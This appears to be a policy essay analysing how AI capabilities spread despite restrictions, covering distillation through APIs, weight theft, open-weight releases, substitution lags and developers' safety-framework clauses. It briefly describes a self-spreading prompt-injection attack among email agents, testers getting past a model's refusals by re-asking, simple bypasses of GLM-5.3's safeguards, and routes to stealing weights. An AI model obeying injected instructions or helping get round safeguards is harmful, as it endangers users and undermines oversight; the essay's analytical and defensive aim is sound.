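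Malicious instructions, by contrast, can spread between AI agents much as a disease does. An agent is an AI system that acts for its user, for example by reading and sending email. An attacker can write a message instructing any agent that reads it to do something harmful and copy the text into its own emails. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this on AI email assistants in 2024. If each affected agent sends the text to 20 others and 1 in 10 of those follows it, R is 2 and the outbreak grows. But only the attacker's text spreads, and the agents receiving it already run on some model, so nobody gains access to a model they lacked. Filtering messages would help against such an outbreak, but limiting who can use frontier models would do little.

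### How answers become training data

Distillation starts with a list of prompts. The copier sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Training changes the student's weights so that the teacher's answer becomes more probable, which means reducing

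loss = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is token number t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives that token after seeing everything before it. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one at 0.9 adds only 0.1. After enough examples, the student also gives similar answers to prompts that were not on the list.

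In the original form of distillation, from 2015, the student model was trained on all the probabilities the teacher model gave at each step, not just the tokens it output. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that APIs don't reveal enough information to do this, so what people now call distillation is training on synthetic data.

DeepSeek openly used the method on its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), the company had R1 write about 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them, and trained several smaller open models on them with no other technique. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a much smaller Chinese project that used American models. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers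 from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query. A team that has saved an answer can train any number of models on it, even after the developer closes the team's account.

A teacher model can supply more than answers. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a list of criteria. Other prompts were meant to produce tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

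### What a distilled copy costs and how good it is

A narrow skill can be very cheap to copy. *DistillGuard* (2026) gives a figure of a few thousand queries costing tens of dollars, but as a reason to study defences rather than as a measured result. Broader copying costs more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the data needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens. That much output from Claude Fable 5 would cost $200,000 at the $50 per million tokens Anthropic charged, or $20,000 at the lowest grey-market rate. The copier also needs a good model to start from and chips to train it.

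Epoch AI also gives the scores of R1 and four of its student models. AIME is a mathematics competition, MATH is a set of competition-style problems, and GPQA is a test of graduate-level science. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
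| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student still solves most of the MATH problems, but it does little better than guessing on GPQA, where each question has four options. Someone who looked only at MATH would think the copy was nearly as good as the original. DeepSeek could also see all of R1's reasoning, an advantage outsiders usually lack because American developers hide most of their models' reasoning.

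The White House made a similar point about misleading benchmarks in an April 2026 memorandum. According to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, distilled models do not fully replicate the originals but perform comparably on select benchmarks at lower cost. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied a day later that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. A student can overtake its teacher if it also learns from other sources. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, probably in large part because Anthropic had distilled it well from unreleased versions of Opus.

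### The accusations against Chinese developers

The three companies that Anthropic accused in February 2026 were DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only 150,000. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

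A second disclosure in June also named Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, puts Alibaba's total at 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP warns that all these figures are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts.

In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, extended the accusation to six companies, adding StepFun and Z.AI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and attributes their "significantly shorter" development timelines to it. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only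 in June, and Moonshot had announced that it would publish K3's weights at the end of July, so Moonshot probably added any such data late in K3's training.

Some of the advisory's details are hard to accept as written. The agencies list the American models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period and more than six months after R1's release in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates, but they cannot have contributed to the original R1.

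Few people dispute that Chinese companies distil American models, but they disagree about whether it is wrong and how much it matters. AsiaOne reported that in talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. A US official familiar with the talks said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

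### How much distillation shortens the lag

No published study appears to measure this in months. The closest estimate comes from Epoch AI, which suggests, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation may let a developer reach broad, near-frontier ability with several times less computing power. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the test. In the R1 experiments, distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA but by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, which is roughly what many Chinese developers face.

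The faster the frontier moves, the fewer months a follower gains from distillation. Suppose, with invented figures, that leading developers multiply their effective computing power (more chips and better methods combined) by ten each year, and that a follower has a tenth of what they have, which puts it 12 months behind. If distillation cuts the follower's computing needs to a third, the tenfold shortfall becomes 3.3-fold, and the lag falls to 12 × log₁₀ 3.3, or about 6 months. If effective computing power grew only fourfold a year, the same saving would shorten the lag by nine or ten months. Similarly, a border closure delays an outbreak for longer when cases abroad grow slowly.

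There are good reasons to think the effect is smaller than the US official believes. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra argues that distilled data mainly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning, which has to use the model's own attempts because another model's answers don't fit. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently. On this view, cutting Chinese developers off from American models would only inconvenience them, since they could pay human experts to write training examples instead.

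Interconnects takes a position in between. It describes DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. It still says that distillation is probably not crucial to these companies, and that its effect on the time gap would probably be hard to measure.

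Benchmark trends also leave it unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese labs catch up. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests, the Chinese frontier was about 26 points behind the American one in September 2023 and about 3 behind in January 2025, by SCSP's approximate reading. By November 2025 the gap had grown again to about 9 points, in a year when several of the alleged campaigns were under way. This counts somewhat against the view that distillation drives the convergence, but distillation may still have helped, since the gap might have grown more without it. SCSP cautions that the data cannot separate Chinese engineering gains from copied ones.

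For one-sided limits, the current gap matters less than what would happen if the leader held back. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) makes this point about a possible slowdown by US companies, and distinguishes what China develops itself from what it gets from the United States. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a developer that keeps its best model from the public also keeps it from most copiers. If Chinese developers depend on distillation as heavily as the US agencies believe, one-sided limits should work better than the small current gap suggests. If the Zyphra researcher is right, rivals would keep advancing on their own.

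Developers who do sell access can try to make their models' answers less useful for training copies. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) change the style of a model's answers to suspicious queries by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. Their method can switch styles from one request to the next. Models trained on these answers consistently learned less, and the original model ran almost as fast as usual. But the method relies on the developer recognising suspicious queries, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay describe it only as a deterrent that raises the copier's costs.

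### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes a model's weights has the original model, at full quality and with no training to do. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in a little over two hours. The thief can then copy it as often as they like. Running it still takes expensive servers, but the thief can run it without the developer's account checks and classifiers.

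The RAND Corporation's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing employees to exploiting software flaws. It proposed five levels of security, the highest of which would have to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The report predates models such as Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking capabilities could help thieves as well as defenders. Weights may also leak without a break-in if many people have legitimate access, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

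A developer can slow the theft of a model by limiting how much data leaves its computers. At 10 gigabytes a day, copying a terabyte of weights takes 100 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Half of a model's weights are of very little use, so the thief gains almost nothing until the copy is nearly complete.

Theft also doesn't necessarily give the public access to a model. A government that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep it secret, because it would lose its advantage by publishing it. The restriction would still keep the model from ordinary criminals, even though it had failed to stop that government.

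### Publishing the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can copy the model without stealing or imitating it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains why publication is permanent. A developer can monitor use, screen requests, ban users and withdraw a model only while it controls access to that model. After publication, people can run copies on private computers that the developer cannot see, and pass them on to others. Those copies remain even if the developer deletes the original download.

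Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because users with the weights can often train the refusals away. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without retraining the model, by asking again a few times.

Open models are also close to the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best of them have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, and AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability. The leading open model in AISI's tests, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, also cost less to run, at about $46 for a long simulated attack compared with $85 for the closed models it matched.

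Z.AI's GLM-5.2 may be a public model that copies capabilities from closed ones. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry also suspected distillation from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.AI did not respond to Axios. If the researchers are right, some capabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic sold through monitored accounts are now available to people neither company can ban.

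Developers can in turn use an open model's output to train another model. The American company Thinking Machines trained its model Inkling partly on text generated by Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was lawful, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would have restricted the same use of their models. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) gives other cases of American developers building on Chinese open models. Capability can therefore pass through several models in a row, much as a disease passes through several people. But each step takes a skilled team, a training run and a decision to copy, so capability spreads far more slowly and deliberately than a disease.

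### One sufficient copy

The twenty leaked accounts in the earlier example made 300,000 requests in 30 days. At 2,000 tokens per answer, that is 600 million tokens, about a seventh of what Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1. A rival that collected these answers might improve its model at a narrow skill without producing a substitute for the original. With seven times as many accounts, it might produce one. If it then published the weights, anyone could use the copy without an account, so the number of leaked accounts would no longer matter.

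Copying therefore has a threshold that ordinary use of leaked accounts lacks, though it differs from the epidemic threshold of R = 1. An outbreak with R above 1 starts small and may still die out by chance, whereas a published model is available to everyone at once and cannot die out.

A simple calculation shows how hard this is to prevent. Suppose n developers could each build a sufficient copy, and each has a probability p of doing so and publishing it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

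1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If six developers each have a 30 per cent chance of releasing an open model in a given year (both numbers are invented), the chance that at least one does so is 88 per cent. Halving each developer's probability to 15 per cent reduces this to 62 per cent, whereas halving the number of leaked accounts halves the harmful answers. At the original rate, the chance over two years is nearly 99 per cent. Real developers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. Epoch AI notes that after DeepSeek published R1, several Chinese companies followed with open models of their own, while Meta and Alibaba have at times moved away from openness.

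How good a copy must be to end a restriction depends on the capability. A copy that can write convincing fraudulent emails may be far too weak to break into a well-defended network, so publishing it ends the restriction on the first capability but not on the second. GLM-5.2 matched the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026 in AISI's tests, but AISI did not treat that as evidence that open models would soon repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

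Even a copy that is capable enough to do harm does so only if someone uses it well. Axios reports that within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round its safeguards. A security consultant who follows those forums said that much of the AI-written malware researchers had seen so far wasn't very good, because the attackers' skill hadn't caught up with their ambitions.

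## When one developer restricts and others do not

A customer turned away by one developer can switch to another company's model if it is about as good and the company has looser rules. The effect of a one-sided restriction therefore depends largely on how long people have to wait for such a substitute.

### The shorter of two delays

Suppose a developer restricts a new model for D months and then opens it to everyone. The first equivalent model without comparable restrictions appears after L months, which is the lag. People who want the capability will take whichever comes first, so the restriction delays them by

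delay = min(D, L)

If a developer restricts a capability for 12 months and a rival releases an equivalent after 5, the restriction delays access by 5 months for anyone willing to switch. During the other 7 months, the developer loses sales and inconveniences legitimate customers without keeping the capability from those users. Extending the restriction to two years would still delay their access by only 5 months. A 3-month restriction would delay it by the full 3 months because the restriction would end before the rival's release. If a rival already sells an equivalent, the restriction causes no delay.

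OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for about as long as public models took to overtake it. The restriction lasted nine months and the overtaking took six to nine, so at most three months of the restriction were wasted.

A developer has to choose the length of its restriction, D, before it knows the lag, L. Suppose it plans a 12-month restriction and thinks the lag is equally likely to be 3, 5 or 16 months. The average lag is 8 months, but the average delay is only (3 + 5 + 12) / 3, or about 6.7 months, because the restriction ends before the longest lag does. Planning with the average lag therefore overstates the delay.

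Additional rivals also shorten the average time until one catches up, even if none of them works any faster. If each rival is equally likely to catch up at any moment in the next 12 months, independently of the others, the first of n rivals catches up after 12 / (n + 1) months on average. That is 6 months with one rival and 2 months with five.

The leakage rate follows from the same reasoning. Suppose the developer keeps its restriction for a whole period of T months, a universal restriction would have kept the capability from everybody throughout, and harm builds up steadily while people have access. If a share s of the harm comes from people who would switch to a substitute, then

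Leakage = s × (1 − L / T)

If the lag is 5 months and everybody switches, the leakage rate is 0.58 over one year and 0.92 over five. If only half the harm comes from people who would switch, the rates are 0.29 and 0.46. Some people won't switch because they lack the money or skill to run an open model, but those barriers are more likely to stop a casual criminal than an organised group.

### When every rival has to hold back

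The lag is longer if the rivals restrict their models too. Suppose there are five rivals, all about equally capable, and each independently restricts access with a probability of 0.9. The chance that all five restrict is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one supplies everybody. Raising one rival's probability to 0.99 would raise the chance that all five restrict only to 0.65. For that chance to reach 0.9, each rival would need a probability of about 0.98.

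The chance that all five developers restrict is 0.59 if they decide independently, but it would be 0.9 if they always made the same decision, for instance because they had all signed one agreement.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described goods of this kind in a 1983 paper, *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*. In his example, each citizen of a low-lying island decides how high to build the dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everybody, so the smallest contribution determines how well the island is protected. A citizen gains nothing by building higher than the lowest dike, just as a developer gains nothing by restricting a model for longer than the lag.

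The islanders have a better chance of cooperating than AI developers do. Islanders who neglect their dikes flood their own land, so each has a reason to match the neighbours' dikes. Hirshleifer concluded that this makes the usual undersupply of public goods less severe. By contrast, the AI developer that restricts least wins the customers the others turn away, while most of the harm falls on the public.

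A developer that is neither greedy nor careless may still open access. In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several parties can each take an action that affects everybody, and each judges in good faith whether it would do more good than harm. The action goes ahead even if only the most optimistic party favours it, so the more parties there are, the more likely it is that one party's mistake decides the outcome.

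Suppose releasing a certain capability would do slightly more harm than good, and each developer has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. With one developer, the chance of a release is 16 per cent. With five developers deciding independently, it is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58 per cent. If the five decided by majority vote, it would be 3 per cent. "The Unilateralist's Curse" recommends that each party weigh the others' judgement along with its own. A developer that sees four capable rivals holding back should ask whether they have noticed something it has missed, though it may also suspect that they have commercial reasons.

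### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It was then well ahead of other models at building exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment.

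Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a harder test, ExploitBench, from 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any code. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview achieved this for 21 of the 41 flaws. The only other model to achieve it did so for two, with the help of proprietary software built around it.

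On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The announcement came 129 days after Anthropic's. The weights were due at the end of August, about 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

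Z.ai quickly improved its model's ability to exploit security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company only fine-tuned GLM-5.2, which it had published in June, instead of training a new model. It gave the model a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, including some that rewarded it for finding security flaws. In Z.ai's own tests, the model's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. The article suggests that Z.ai wanted a model that could find flaws and had not intended such a large gain in exploiting them.

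Baptista and Chen of Reuters compared Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.3 with those for Mythos 5, the restricted model that Anthropic released in June. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws and confirm that they are real, with 84.5 per cent against 83.8. It scored far lower on ExploitBench, with 54.4 against 78.0.

But Mythos 5 was Anthropic's second restricted model. The first was Mythos Preview, in April, so measuring how long that restriction effectively lasted means comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had run the same benchmark for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), with the closed models' outer safeguards switched off. The table combines Z.ai's results with CAISI's, including a later one from CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K3.

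| Model | Released in 2026 | Who could use it | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Selected defenders | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Public, with safeguards | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Anyone (open weights) | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | June | Selected defenders | 78.0% | Z.ai |
| Kimi K3 | July | Anyone (open weights) | 32% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Anyone (open weights) | 54.4% | Z.ai |

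The two testers' scores are not exactly comparable. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 is three points higher than CAISI's, and GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview differ by about the same amount. So on this benchmark, the open model of August was about as good as the restricted model of April.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. In their tests, simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

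Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open models as dangerous, but other testers have also found that GLM-5.3 can do real damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study from October in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before the fixes had reached users, for about $1,000 each. It has more difficulty with longer attacks. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was worse than the results of the leading closed models.

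### Different customers wait for different substitutes

Some of the people Anthropic turned away in April did not have to wait until August. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 per cent of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 65.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. But it was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits.

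A security researcher whose work resembled the puzzles might therefore have found a good substitute within weeks, if OpenAI's safeguards allowed the requests. Somebody planning a real attack needed a model whose owner would not refuse requests or monitor use, and had to wait for open weights. In this case, the restriction delayed dangerous users longer than many legitimate ones, as Anthropic would have wanted.

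Defenders can also switch to another developer's model when one developer's restrictions block them. Axios reports that when the AI company Hugging Face investigated a breach of its systems, safeguards kept American frontier models from helping, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. This kind of substitution does no harm and may prevent some. But a developer that turns away defenders also sends business to its least restrictive competitors, which could help them pay for their next model. The effect resembles the extra travel from locked-down American counties to open ones, although nobody has measured how large it is for AI.

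A commentary in Lawfare calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It predicts that everyone will have a model as capable as Mythos 5 running on a desktop computer, and recommends that governments concentrate on better cybersecurity. Events since April support the claim that the battle is unwinnable, at least for Mythos Preview. Running such a model on a desktop is further off, since GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and a model of that size needs a server.

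Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic expected the capability to spread eventually to many other models and wanted to give defenders a head start, during which defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Exclusivity ended within five months, but the restriction gained nearly all the delay that the substitution model allows.

### How long the lag is

One pair of models is a poor basis for planning, but several organisations have estimated the lag more generally. They usually test an open model, find the earliest closed model that performed about as well, and count the months between the two releases.

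AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months for models released in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and on a wider range of tasks. Edwards and Emberson (2026) used Epoch AI's general capability index in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, and Epoch AI later published a separate estimate for hacking.

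| Source | Open models tested | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Releases from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
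| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Part of the spread comes from differences between the tasks. AISI's short tasks each test a specific skill, such as reverse engineering a program. Its long ones require the model to plan and carry out an entire attack on a simulated network. GLM-5.2 got as far through the main simulation as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November, before stalling. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep working towards a distant goal. AISI treats the longer lag, which comes from the simulations, as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

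Easy tests can hide a large gap between models. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, CAISI measured 91.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 92.9 per cent for Mythos Preview, both close to the highest score possible. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 41.7 and 80.1 per cent. PortBench is also private, so no developer could have trained a model on its questions. An estimate of the lag between models that relies mainly on old public tests would probably be too short.

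The estimates also differ on whether open models are closest to the frontier in hacking. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking and six in general ability. Epoch AI's two estimates put open models four months behind in general ability and six to seven in hacking. Timing may explain some of the difference. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a large jump in hacking ability. Epoch AI's hacking estimate dates from October, when an open model had to be far better at hacking to count as close to the frontier.

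The lag also depends on the level of ability being matched. GLM-5.2 brought open models to the level of Opus 4.6 after four months, but the lag for Mythos Preview could be longer or shorter. Only that second lag matters for the restriction on Mythos Preview, and nobody can measure it until a rival reaches that level.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was around 7 months ahead of the trend. If open models had stayed 4 to 7 months behind that trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview after 11 to 14 months. Judging by ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 matched it in under five months.

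Epoch AI's later estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag casts some doubt on whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. If Epoch AI counted from the release, GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's wider set of benchmarks, and the true lag is longer than five months. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically on hacking tasks, so it may have caught up on some kinds of exploit and not on others. But the wider set also mostly tests exploits, so this may not explain the whole difference.

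Restricting a model for a year or more has recently delayed wider access to similar hacking abilities by only about four to seven months. The delay could be shorter or longer for the next model. AISI also cautions against applying its figures to other abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, where the lag might be quite different.

Both the size of the lag and its trend are unclear. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell between 2025 and 2026, while Edwards and Emberson's estimate of the general lag grew slightly, from three months to four. A developer could reasonably plan for a short lag, especially since distillation may shorten it further.

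### Restraint that spreads

The substitution model assumes that the restricting developer can't influence the lag, but one company's restriction might make its rivals more cautious. A week after the Mythos Preview announcement, OpenAI limited its own hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security professionals. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights. According to KrASIA, it reserved the most sensitive security functions for selected partners and verified users under a "trusted access" programme, which has nearly the same name as OpenAI's.

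A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Companies in the United States set a similar precedent in 2019 by holding back larger language models while OpenAI was withholding GPT-2.

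When several rivals are close behind, a developer that restricts access could make a difference by influencing each of them even modestly. If its example raised each of five rivals' chance of restricting from 0.8 to 0.9, the chance that all five restricted would rise from 0.33 to 0.59. The example would then have more effect than the restriction itself, which does little as long as any rival does not restrict. Similarly, stay-at-home orders in some American states reduced movement in others in 2020.

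The evidence that restraint spread in 2026 is thin. OpenAI is unlikely to have built and tested GPT-5.4-Cyber in a week, so it had probably planned a limited release before it saw Anthropic's. Companies with similarly dangerous models may also reach similar decisions independently. Whether Anthropic's example made a difference depends on what OpenAI and Z.ai would have done without it, and their conduct does not reveal that.

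The copied restrictions were also weaker than the original. Z.ai's two-week delay made up about a tenth of the time between the Mythos Preview announcement and the release of the open weights. The delay let the company test and strengthen its safeguards and gave its security partners a short head start. Z.ai acknowledged that after the release it could not control how people changed or used the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their strongest hacking models and have no planned end date for that requirement.

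Competition can also loosen restrictions. In June, OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive and more capable, and it outperformed Mythos 5 on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Vetted defenders may well have needed these changes, but two companies competing for the same defenders each have a reason to refuse them less often than the other does.

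Z.ai's reasons fit the unilateralist's curse better than a race for customers. The company argued that openness should help defenders as well as attackers, and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The two companies disagreed about whether publication would do more good than harm, and Z.ai's view prevailed because publication required only one company to go ahead.

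### Clauses about rivals

Developers account for the same problem in their safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards each one requires. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

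Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy long contained a similar clause. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if this happened, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry would need to adopt.

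The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. It adds that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. Developers revise such frameworks often, so later versions may set different conditions.

The substitution model supports the reasoning behind such clauses up to a point. Once anyone can download an equivalent model, a developer that keeps turning people away loses customers and prevents little harm. It may also lose influence over how the industry develops if less careful companies take its place.

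If three companies supply the same dangerous capability without safeguards, each can truthfully say that it adds almost no harm, because its customers would go to the other two if it withdrew. Yet together the three cause all of the harm. A rule based only on the additional risk from one company's model therefore permits an outcome that none of them would have chosen alone.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival limits the damage only slightly if the rival is very lax. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and three careful developers are at 8 when a fourth publishes a model at 1. The condition alone would let all three fall to 2, as if Hirshleifer's islanders lowered their dikes to just above the lowest one. OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, is stricter, but the company itself judges whether it is met.

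GLM-5.3 gives a developer some grounds for relaxing safeguards on exploits of the kind that Mythos Preview could build in April, but none for the harder exploits that only Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could build in August, when both scored more than 20 points higher on ExploitBench. A developer that stays ahead always has some capability that has no open substitute yet, and its safeguards still delay access to that capability.

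## When one country restricts and others do not

A government that acts alone to restrict AI access can bind its own developers but not suppliers abroad. How much this weakens the restriction depends on whose use the government wants to stop. It may want to keep its own residents from using a model, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023, or to keep foreigners from using a model built at home, as the United States did in June 2026. A ban on use by residents can protect them from harm that arises from their own use, but not from a foreigner who uses the same model to attack them. A ban on use by foreigners is meant to prevent such attacks, and it fails if they can still get access or find a substitute.

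### Banning a model at home

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the personal data it trained on. The ban lasted about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used the ban to measure how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. It compared about 1,800 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with about 6,400 users in Austria and France, before and after the ban.

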